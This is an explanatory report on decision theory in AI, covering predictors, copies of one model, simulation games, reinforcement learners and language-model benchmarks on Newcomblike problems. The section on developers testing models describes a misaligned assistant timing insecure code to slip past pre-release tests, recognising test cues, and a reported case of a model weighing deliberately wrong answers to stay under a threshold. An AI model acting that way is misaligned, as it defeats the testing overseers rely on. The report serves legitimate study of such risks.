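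The opponent's preferences don't affect what the agent should do, but it matters whether she would have acted differently against another kind of agent. No procedure can earn more than $1 against a fixed 9, but another procedure might have earned more against an opponent who wrote 9 because she knew the agent would give way. If she would write 9 against any powerful predictor, even one that always writes 5, then her 9 is fixed for such predictors too, and the game is unfair because her number depends on the agent's abilities instead of its behaviour.

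A person who says that the agent chose badly should therefore name a procedure that would do better, and check how it does against other opponents in the same game. The table gives the agent's average payoff in dollars:

| Agent's procedure | Opponent always writes 9 | Opponent learns the procedure, then chooses | Opponent always writes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the opponent's number and take what is left | 1 | 1 | 5 |
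| Always write 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always write 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Forecast, but often refuse demands above 5 | 0.55 | 5 | 5 |

Always writing 9 does best against an opponent who learns the agent's procedure, but it earns nothing against the other two opponents or a copy of itself. The last row is the policy described earlier, which gives way to a demand for $9 about 55 per cent of the time. Compared with always giving way, it earns $0.45 less against the rock and $4 more against an opponent who learns the policy. If every opponent is one of those two kinds, it earns more on average than always giving way unless more than about nine in ten are rocks.

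## Checking whether the same conditions occur in real AI systems

An agent that often refuses greedy demands earned more than one that always gives way, unless more than about nine in ten of its opponents were rocks. Nobody can work out the real share of rocks from the game alone. To apply a toy problem to a real system, someone has to identify what in the system would correspond to each stipulation, then work out how far the system can depart from that stipulation before the recommended act changes.

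| Stipulation | What might play its part | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The other player is a copy | Another instance of the same model | Whether its choice varies with the agent's when the two have different instructions |
| Somebody predicts the agent | A customer, rival or developer who can run the model or read its code | How much the forecast changes if the agent's choice changes |
| The predictor acts on the forecast | A decision to trade, threaten or release a product | Whether the predictor would do the same without a forecast |
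| The agent knows about the predictor | Its instructions or training data | Whether it can tell a trial run from the real thing |
| The players meet once | A single transaction | Whether they will deal again, or others will hear what happened |
| No agreement binds them | An exchange between two programs | Whether the owners could sign a contract |
| The listed payoffs are complete | The owners' instructions and interests | What each side gets if the deal fails |

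Departures from a toy problem's stipulations can together change which choice is better, even if each is harmless alone, so relaxing the stipulations separately isn't enough. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is still better if the twin matches the agent only 80 per cent of the time. It is also better against an exact copy if the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 5. With both changes, cooperating is worth 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 5 = 1.8, so the agent should defect.

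### Many copies of one model

Humans almost never play against copies of themselves, but AI systems could, because people routinely copy software. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that different people may use copies or near-copies of one agent to act on their behalf.

They also describe a game that shows how bad the outcome could be. Two agents each supply one part of a service at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent scores the overall quality, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if the parts are equal. If both supply 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 10, and each agent can keep gaining by going one step below the other until both supply 0 and score 2. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives the worst possible service even though each agent cares almost entirely about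 its quality.

Exact copies that can't choose differently should supply 7. For near-copies, suppose the other agent supplies 7 if this one does, and drops to 6 with probability d if this one drops to 6. Dropping to 6 is then worth 8 if the other agent also drops and 10 if it doesn't, which averages 10 − 2d. Staying at 7 is better if d is above one half.

Knowing that two agents run the same model isn't enough to determine d. One may have instructions to cut costs and the other to protect a brand, and they may have read different documents. Their choices may also match for a reason unrelated to their reasoning, such as a shared instruction to supply 7, in which case they would still match if one of them reasoned differently.

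The strength of the dependence may also vary with how often the player already cooperates. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a player who cooperates with probability p thinks her twin will cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Her twin's probability rises by only about 2 percentage points if she goes from never cooperating to cooperating 10 per cent of the time, but by about 10 points if she goes from 45 to 55 per cent. A researcher who nudged a model that nearly always defects could therefore find almost no dependence and wrongly conclude that there was none at any rate of cooperation.

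Coordination between AI agents is also harder to interpret when they can communicate. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that coordinated with one another. These agents exchanged messages, so their coordination isn't evidence that copies cooperate without communicating.

### Outsiders who can run the model

The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule, but a company that can run another company's model will do so only when learning what the model will do is worth the expense. The other company will take this into account. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do.

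In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice would normally refuse, so Bobble shows her part of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to find out what the assistant will do.

If Alice always checked, Bobble would always cooperate and the $7,000 she spends on checking would be wasted, but if she never checked, Bobble would steal. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, and Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. A cheaper check wouldn't make her check more often. At $1,000, she would still check five times in six, but Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the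 time. There is also an equilibrium in which Alice expects theft and walks away without checking.

Bobble can cooperate without an unusual decision theory. It instructs the assistant before Alice checks, so its instructions cause her decision, and causal decision theory (CDT) handles the case well. The philosophical problem returns if the assistant decides for itself after the money arrives, because it is then in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker once he has reached town.

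Access to the other side's model can also hurt the party that has it. Kovařík and colleagues give this game, in which the simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Down | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2. If the simulator can look at the column player's move first, the column player can choose Right, expecting the simulator to reply with Up and get 1. When looking is free, both outcomes are possible, but if somebody pays the simulator to look, only the outcome that is worse for the simulator remains. The human in the integer-sum game benefits from the same effect.

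Simulation sometimes makes both sides worse off. In another of their examples, two people are considering starting a business in which one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password, nobody would agree to the partnership.

Before treating an outsider as a predictor, one should check that the outsider is running the same model it will face. The party supplying the code might provide a fake version or change the code afterwards. The model might also detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

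An agent may behave differently if it is unsure whether it is in a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that wants to stop trading agents from using a harmful strategy that is hard to detect in the real market. The regulator places copies of the agents in a simulated exchange and fines the owners real money when a copy uses the strategy. Suppose it simulates half of all agents once each, and the strategy earns g in the real market. An agent that always uses the strategy earns its owner g but costs them half the fine on average, so the fine must be more than 2g to deter its use.

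An agent that asks how likely it is to be the copy may get a different figure. Two methods of counting, both with defenders, give one third and one quarter. Under CDT, a fine above 2g is enough if the agent uses the first method, but the fine must be above 3g if it uses the second. An agent that combines the second method with evidential decision theory (EDT) gets 2g again, because it treats its choice as evidence of what its copy does. A regulator setting the fine therefore needs to know both how the agents count copies and which decision theory they follow.

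### Developers who test a model before release

A developer who tests a model before releasing it is also a predictor. The developer runs the model, forecasts how it will behave in use, and decides whether to release it based on that forecast. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues analyse this as a game in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025).

A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no insecure code, releases it for 10,000 uses. The company starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once people are using it. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1 per cent of the time whether or not it was being tested, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

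Now suppose the assistant chooses how often to misbehave, but can't tell a test from real use. It values each piece of insecure code in real use at 1, and everything else at 0. Its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it goes on to write about 10 pieces of insecure code. A clean result reduces the chance of misalignment only from 50 to about 27 per cent. With 2,000 tests, the assistant would misbehave half as often, which would halve the harm, but the tests wouldn't catch the assistant any more often.

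This result is sensitive to the assistant's preferences. If it values writing secure code in real use even a thousandth as much as writing insecure code, being released is valuable enough that it never misbehaves.

The result also depends on what the assistant can recognise. Suppose one real use in a hundred contains something that could never appear in a test, and nothing in a test reveals that it is a test. The assistant can misbehave only when it sees such a sign, so it passes every test and writes 100 pieces of insecure code. Adding tests makes no difference. Now suppose instead that it recognises 990 of the 1,000 tests but can never be sure that a use is real. It behaves well in those 990, so only the other ten restrain it. Its best plan is to misbehave in one in eleven of the tasks it can't identify. This gives it about a 39 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about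 900 pieces of insecure code.

A developer can't assume that its tests are indistinguishable from real use. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7 recognised that it was in a test, considered giving wrong answers to stay below a threshold, and then gave the right ones. The assistant might also find ways to cause harm that look like honest mistakes or that nobody notices, and running more tests won't help if the testers can't detect the harm.

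A system can behave differently in tests without reasoning about its testers. In one experiment, researchers wanted digital organisms that reproduced slowly, so they measured reproduction in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly only in those episodes. Selection produced this difference without any organism planning it.

### When prediction is only partly accurate

Soares and Fallenstein think Newcomblike situations arise easily whenever others know something about how an agent makes decisions, and act on their predictions of what it will do.

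The size of the effect depends on how the predictor makes its errors. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, so one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. The predictor could reach this accuracy by simulating half of the agents and tossing a coin for the rest. Half of its forecasts would then not depend on the agent, but taking one box would still raise the chance of getting the million by 50 percentage points, an average gain of $500,000 in return for giving up $1,000.

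One can estimate the same quantities for a real system without calling anyone a predictor. Suppose a supplier's agent could save $1,000 by cutting corners, and the customer will decide whether to renew a $20,000 contract before seeing the result. If customers renew 80 per cent of the time with agents that would do honest work and 70 per cent of the time with agents that wouldn't, being honest is worth $2,000 in expected renewals. If the second figure is 78 per cent, being honest is worth only $400, less than the $1,000 saved by cutting corners, so the customer's forecast doesn't give the agent enough reason to be honest.

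This assumes that the customer responds to how the agent decides. If honest agents instead just tend to work for firms with better salespeople, a CDT agent would cut the corner. An EDT agent that didn't know which kind of firm it worked for might still do honest work, because doing so would be evidence that its firm had better salespeople.

### What usually dissolves the problem

Many situations that look like a one-shot dilemma have an ordinary solution that doesn't require either player to reason about copies. If two players expect to meet again, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. With this report's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a player who cooperates gets 2 in every round, while one who defects gets 3 once and 1 afterwards. If the chance of another round is always g, cooperating gives an expected total of 2/(1 − g) and defecting gives 3 + g/(1 − g), so cooperating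 is at least as good when g is one half or more.

Reputation can sustain cooperation even between people who never meet twice, provided that others learn how they behaved. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that this cooperation can be fragile. In a model of players on a social network, a gradual change in conditions made the group that could sustain cooperation shrink suddenly from everyone to no one. Reputation also needs a stable identity. An agent that opens a new account for every deal has no reputation to lose, and if an agent's owner replaces the underlying model every few months, its record may no longer describe how it behaves.

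An enforceable agreement can remove a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each left to give. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. If both give locally, each gets 30,000 units, and if both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000. If only one gives locally, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. The funds are in a Prisoner's Dilemma unless each can make its climate donation conditional on the other's.

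If no court will enforce an agreement, the players may still be able to take turns giving up options. Each removes one and lets the other verify the removal before the next step, as countries do when they dismantle warheads. Software could do this by adding code that rules out certain actions. Taking turns doesn't always lead to a good outcome, because at some stage one side may do better by stopping.

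These remedies leave open how to divide the gains. Repeated play supports many arrangements, and two agents that each hold out for the one they prefer can end up with none.

Private randomness limits what a predictor can learn. Someone who can run a language model but can't see the random numbers it will use may learn the odds of each answer without learning which one it will give. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that private randomness can destroy the benefit of simulation.

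In their version of the trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. She can pay $2,000 to learn how often it will cooperate. Once she has paid, lending is worthwhile if the robot cooperates more than 83.3 per cent of the time, so Bob has no reason to build one that cooperates much more often than that. But at that rate she doesn't earn back her $2,000, so she has no reason to pay for the check, and she won't lend without it.

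Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can partially trust the robot. Suppose partial trust would earn her $10,000 if the robot cooperates and cost her $25,000 if it defects. She then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2 per cent of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he usually builds a robot that meets this standard, and Alice makes about $5,900 before paying for the simulation. Both make money in one equilibrium, although Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects.

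### How much idealisation is useful

Some people doubt that toy problems are worth studying, because so many ordinary features of a situation can resolve them. A LessWrong contributor complained that people who write these problems keep removing the natural ways out. For example, when someone is late for a date, people normally send a text message. To make this a formal problem, the writer forbids the message, then forbids any guess based on custom, and ends up with a situation that a normal person would avoid.

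On this view, the resulting models are brittle. If you move a planet by a millimetre, a model of gravity still gives nearly the same orbit a moment later. But people say that learning a little about how Newcomb's predictor works makes it a different problem. The critic proposed restating each new problem as a parlour game that ordinary people could play for about ten dollars, and treating a failure to do so as information about the problem.

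Defenders compared toy problems to controlled experiments, or to programmers' tests of one part of a program. Setting a predictor's accuracy to 100 per cent removes a variable, which one can restore later. Someone who can't get a simple invented case right has no obvious reason to expect success with a complicated real one. One defender added that a model should be stable only if the world is, and should show abrupt changes where they occur.

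The critics replied that removing familiar details may make a problem harder to think about, even if it makes the logic cleaner. In a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, people do better when the cards are about drinks and drinking ages than when they show letters and numbers.

Soares and Fallenstein defend idealisation by arguing that extreme cases help define an ideal decision and that prediction needn't be perfect. The second point can be checked for each problem. The thresholds worked out earlier show that EDT gives the same answers to Newcomb's problem and the twin game even when prediction is fairly poor, but makes its mistake in Evidential Blackmail only if the predictor is nearly perfect. So the complaint about brittleness is fair for Evidential Blackmail as a guide to practice, but not for Newcomb's problem, at least as far as the predictor's accuracy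 is concerned.

Accuracy isn't the only assumption to check, since a problem can persist when predictions are imperfect but disappear once the players can sign a contract. In their work on testing, Kovařík and colleagues call their own models toy models and consider them useful because explicit assumptions are easier to criticise. They warn against applying a model's result to reality when it doesn't hold there. For example, someone could conclude from a model where tests are indistinguishable from real use that enough tests would make the harm arbitrarily small, and forget that a real system might recognise some of the tests.

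### Two purchasing agents

The integer-sum game easily passes the parlour-game test, since two people could play it for ten dollars. It is harder to carry over to a business negotiation. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, can save $10,000 by placing a joint order. Each has an AI purchasing agent that submits a sealed claim in whole thousands of dollars. If the claims add up to $10,000 or less, the order goes ahead and each firm gets what its agent claimed. Otherwise, neither saves anything. Alder can query Birch's model in advance.

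This case matches the integer-sum game if Alder always queries the model, the model always predicts Birch's claim correctly, Alder's agent then claims whatever is left, and Birch's agent knows all this. The firms must also have no other deal available and no future dealings. Birch's agent should then claim $9,000, and Alder's will claim $1,000.

If Birch's agent doesn't know about the query, the advantage can move to Alder. Birch's agent might expect an ordinary negotiation and claim $4,000 to be safe, and Alder's agent would see this and claim $6,000. Better prediction is a disadvantage only when the other side knows about it and can exploit it.

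A small charge for the query also creates a new equilibrium. If the query costs Alder $100, Alder's agent queries five times in nine in this equilibrium and claims $5,000 whenever it doesn't query. Birch's agent makes a $9,000 claim 10 per cent of the time, which is just often enough to make the query worth $100, and otherwise claims $5,000. The order goes ahead on a $9,000 claim only if Alder's agent has queried, so that claim is worth 5/9 · $9,000 = $5,000 on average, the same as claiming $5,000 outright. Birch gets $5,000 on average and Alder $4,500. The old split of $9,000 for Birch and $1,000 for Alder is still an equilibrium, because an Alder agent that is sure of a $9,000 claim can claim $1,000 without paying for the query.

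Private randomness would hurt Birch, as it hurt Bob when Alice had to trust his robot fully or not at all. Suppose Birch's model claims $9,000 with probability w and $5,000 otherwise, and the query reveals only w. Claiming $5,000 would earn Alder's agent $5,000 · (1 − w) on average, while claiming $1,000 would earn it $1,000 for certain, so it claims $1,000 only if w is above 0.8. If w is 0.7, it claims $5,000, the order fails 70 per cent of the time, and Birch gets $1,500 on average. A firm that wants to exploit the other side's forecast should therefore make its agent as predictable as possible.

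Birch's agent might also recognise queries and answer $9,000 to each, but submit a safer claim in the real negotiation. If Alder suspects this, it has less reason to back down when a query returns $9,000.

Other changes need only a little arithmetic:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Alder can get $2,000 from another deal if this one fails | Birch's agent should claim $7,000, the most that leaves Alder better off than the other deal |
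| The owners sign a contract that fines any claim above $5,000 by more than $4,000 | Claiming $9,000 instead of $5,000 gains Birch at most $4,000, so its agent claims $5,000 |
| The firms may negotiate again | Refusing a $9,000 claim costs Alder $1,000 now. If one refusal secures equal splits from then on, it pays when the chance of each further round is above 20 per cent |

Someone who thinks a real negotiation is an integer-sum game should therefore be able to say what the query costs, what it reveals, and what each firm gets if the order fails. To test separately whether Birch's agent would demand $9,000, one could tell the agent about the query in some trials and not in others.

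## Testing what trained systems do

A test of Birch's purchasing agent could show whether it claims more when it expects a forecast, but it wouldn't show that the agent follows evidential decision theory (EDT) or any other theory. A language model's habits of choice come from its training, in which developers teach it to predict text and then reward some of its answers over others. Nobody writes a decision theory into it. A theory's recommendation in a toy problem is therefore a poor guide to what the model will do, unless training happens to make it choose the way the theory does.

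Researchers can measure at least three things about a trained system:

- what it says when someone asks which decision theory is right
- whether it can work out what each theory recommends
- what it does when it has to choose

These can differ, just as a philosophy student can explain causal decision theory (CDT) perfectly in an exam and still take one box.

### What a learner settles on

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what such a system learns when outcomes depend on its policy as well as its actions. In their example, a company has a self-driving car choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day. Careful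 driving presumably gives better results, because having fewer accidents outweighs the longer journeys. The company then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and journeys take much longer than they did in the experiment.

Bell and colleagues call this kind of setting a Newcomblike decision process. The reward and the next situation can depend on the current situation, on the action, and directly on the policy, meaning the agent's probability of choosing each action. Unlike in most game theory, the other parties don't have to respond rationally to the policy.

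The learners in their study are value-based. Such a learner keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each action, corrects it whenever it tries the action, and increasingly takes whichever action has the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. If the agent takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. The average rewards are:

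- One box: 10x
- Both boxes: 10x + 5

Taking both boxes earns 5 more whatever x is, so the learner comes to do it more often. That lowers x, which reduces the rewards for both actions. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, although an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because the opaque box is then full and taking both would earn 15. Always taking both is ratifiable, because the opaque box is then empty and taking both earns 5 instead of nothing. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy at all, that policy is ratifiable, assuming that the learner's estimates become accurate and that in the long run it almost always takes the action it rates highest. Under a policy that wasn't ratifiable,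 another action would eventually have a higher estimated value, and the learner would switch to it.

The assumption that the estimates are accurate holds only if the learner keeps trying every action. If it stops exploring early, it may never find out that taking both boxes pays more, and it can keep taking one box indefinitely.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce CDT agents. In the more familiar version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't evade the forecast by randomising. The learner's estimates would then approach the averages that an EDT agent calculates, so the same learner would take one box if the predictor were accurate enough. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know the odds of each action without knowing which one the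 program will take.

The theorem also applies to copies. When the other player in a symmetric game follows the same policy as the learner, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such policy is to defect. Whatever policy the copies share, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so the learner drifts towards defecting even though this lowers its average payoff.

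The integer-sum game has several ratifiable policies. Suppose the learner plays repeatedly against someone who knows its policy and claims whatever is left. Always writing 5 is ratifiable, but so is always writing 1, because the other player then writes 9 and any higher number earns the learner nothing. A learner that started with small demands could keep making them forever. Its low earnings would result from where it started, so they wouldn't show how it reasons about players who commit first.

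### When learning never settles

Every Newcomblike process in which small changes of policy have only small effects has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. In one example, a man tries to avoid Death by choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. If Death knows the man's policy but not his final choice, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner takes its top-rated action except for occasional random exploration, so it can never mix evenly. Death usually waits in whichever city the learner mostly chooses, so the other city starts to look better and the learner keeps switching.

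Another common type, the softmax learner, gives every action some probability and favours the ones with higher estimates. It can settle on a mixture of actions. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, where the best policy is to flee two-thirds of the time. They varied how quickly the learner reduced its randomness, running at least 20,000 simulations for each rate, and it reliably found this policy if the reduction was slow enough.

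Softmax learners can fail too. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. They prove that the learner almost surely never settles, because near that policy its observations push it further away.

A more natural case is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -10. A learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper does best, then moves on to scissors and back to rock. In simulations, learners kept cycling, and for one type the cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners never settle, but haven't proved it. If a researcher tested such a system only once, the result would depend on when they tested it.

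These results cover simple learners that estimate the value of each action. The theorems don't cover the way developers usually train language models, which is to directly adjust the probabilities of whole answers. The result also depends on what the learner assigns values to. In earlier work, a learner that valued whole policies tended towards the one with the highest average reward, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. Bell and colleagues also expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike. The car's situation is an example, because its surroundings mostly respond to what it does and not to its policy.

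### Whether models know what the theories recommend

In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a set of questions for testing language models on Newcomblike problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability, such as whether a model can work out what a CDT agent would do in a given situation, and have correct answers. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box, and have no correct answers. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on the capability questions.

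Models now do very well on the capability questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98 per cent of them right, missing only about eight. So when a model this strong defects against its twin, it probably knows what EDT recommends. Scores this high also leave little room to tell the strongest models apart.

Judging whether a theory is right takes more than knowing what it recommends. In another test from the same index, models rate 1,461 objections to short position texts on topics that include decision theory, other philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. Cooper and colleagues compare these ratings with those of expert researchers. The best models still score well below the level that Cooper and colleagues think is achievable. The scores don't isolate decision theory, but they are a reason not to treat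 a model's preferred theory as expert testimony.

### What models say they prefer

The 2024 work found that more capable models gave more answers in line with EDT. The researchers tested whether this was only because all the models leaned towards EDT and the stronger ones were better at working out which answer it recommends. They compared models' attitudes to particular scenarios while allowing for how well each model understood those scenarios, and general capability still predicted more support for EDT.

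*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar finding from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. In a recent comparison across companies, the correlation between capability and preferring EDT's answers to CDT's was about 0.8. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's.

Nobody has established why more capable models tend to favor EDT. More intelligent systems may be discovering that EDT is correct, but newer models are usually more capable, so anything else that changed over the same years could also produce the correlation. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts support for EDT as well as capability does. People have suggested that Anthropic trains on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, and that other companies train on Claude's output.

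The label "EDT" can also mislead, because functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) give the same answers as EDT to most DTBench questions. A high EDT score therefore mostly shows that a model rejects CDT's answers. When asked directly, models typically say they prefer FDT or UDT.

Even a low score can be hard to interpret. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's departures from EDT in a discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about the system card. Cooper found 17 ordinary questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT, and on 13 of them EDT and FDT recommend the same answer. Another 16 departures came from questions that also measure something else. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends, and the model has to decide whether the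 assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give it too.

Wording can also change the answer to Newcomb's problem itself. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal poll in which every major model the author asked took one box. The author describes the poll as an exploration and says a rigorous test would repeat the questions thousands of times. Someone else found that Claude Fable 5 takes both boxes by default, but takes one when the prompt tells it to ignore what most philosophers think, so such polls at least partly measure deference to philosophers.

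### Training a model against its own copies

In 2026, researchers tested whether training could change a model's view of decision theory. They used Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 32 versions of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Every prompt explains that the other player is the same model. In one version, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the score depends on whether the haikus mention a river. If both copies cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector earns 2 in half the prompts and 10 in the other half.

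For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers and graded each by its average score against the other 15. They then made answers graded above the group's average more likely and those graded below it less likely.

Suppose that two cooperators score 1 point each, two defectors score 0, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 2. If 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75. Defectors score above it and cooperators below it, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to defection and weakens the reasoning that led to cooperation. This continues until nearly every answer defects and the average is close to zero. Bell and colleagues describe the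 same dynamics among copies, although the training method is different.

After 70 rounds of this, the researchers asked the model which decision theory is correct. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to choose CDT. Most of the other answers named theories such as FDT and UDT. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 samples.

The change also showed up on DTBench's 130 attitude questions. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The net shift of 22 was about a third of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT. The training prompts hadn't asked which theory was correct, so the effect had spread from the model's choices to its stated opinions.

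The change spread unevenly. Before training, the model never said that cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 samples. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with most LessWrong users that cooperation is rational. A single question about the model's opinion could therefore have missed the change.

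One reader who prefers FDT objected that FDT probably ought to recommend defecting in this set-up too. The grading offers a possible reason. If the copies care only about how far they are above their group's average, they all score zero when they act alike, whether they cooperate or defect, and defectors score higher when the copies act differently. However, the prompts described points and not this grading, and a model that cares about the points should take the dependence between copies into account.

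Even then, always cooperating isn't the best policy in every prompt. When defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points, copies that each independently cooperate with probability x average 9x − 8x² points. The best x is 9/16, which gives each copy about 2.5 points, compared with 1 if they always cooperate. In those prompts, an FDT agent that could randomise should defect almost half the time. Defecting is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted CDT, and the change in its abstract opinions is better evidence. The same reader thought this change made sense anyway, because the argument that CDT recommends defecting here is simpler and people generally associate CDT with defection.

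The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to find. They trained one model only on these games, and they don't know how large the effect would be in commercial training, where the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier. As a countermeasure, they suggest having the model pick the policy it would want every copy in its position to follow. When the temptation is 2 points, every copy then cooperates and gets the same grade, so training has no defections to strengthen. With larger temptations, the model would also need a source of random numbers.

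### How models act towards similar players

Kimi K2.6 is also one of nine models that Kundu and colleagues tested without any special training. They told each model that it was playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and gave it a score for how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They collected ten answers at each level. They also ran the game without mentioning similarity, and every model except the older GPT-4o then defected almost every time. Adding the score changed their behaviour in different ways:

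| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level, even 100 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reached 70 per cent at a score of 80, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, with a slow rise |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | Rose from never to always, reaching "always" at a score between 60 and 80 |

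The models' written reasoning helps explain where the six switched. Some treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same move, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier and a score of X, cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when X is above 50 per cent. In a few cases a model assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite move, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent, as in the twin game. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as a CDT agent does.

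Kundu and colleagues had another model sort these explanations into 17 types. Maximising one's own payoff was a common reason throughout, while appeals to the players' joint welfare were mostly absent. Reasoning like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of explanations. The models therefore seem to cooperate because they expect it to raise their own payoff rather than out of kindness, at least if their written reasoning reflects what drives the choice.

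Another part of the study casts doubt on how well the models understand the dependence. Kundu and colleagues told five of them how the similarity score had supposedly been calculated. Some versions of the prompt based it on answers to moral dilemmas or Newcomblike problems, and others on random coin tosses or die rolls. Similar coin tosses are no evidence that two players will make the same choice, but only DeepSeek and Gemma treated those scores as noise. Even so, when the meaningless score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Some models also cooperated when the prompt mentioned an unavailable similarity score, and some cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference.

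Real similarity scores had a related problem. Kundu and colleagues gave five models questions from four existing tests and measured how often their answers agreed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models agreed so little that they nearly always defected when they saw the resulting scores. Their average payoff was 1.02, compared with 2 if everyone had cooperated. When the models instead read one another's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff on the same test rose to 1.62.

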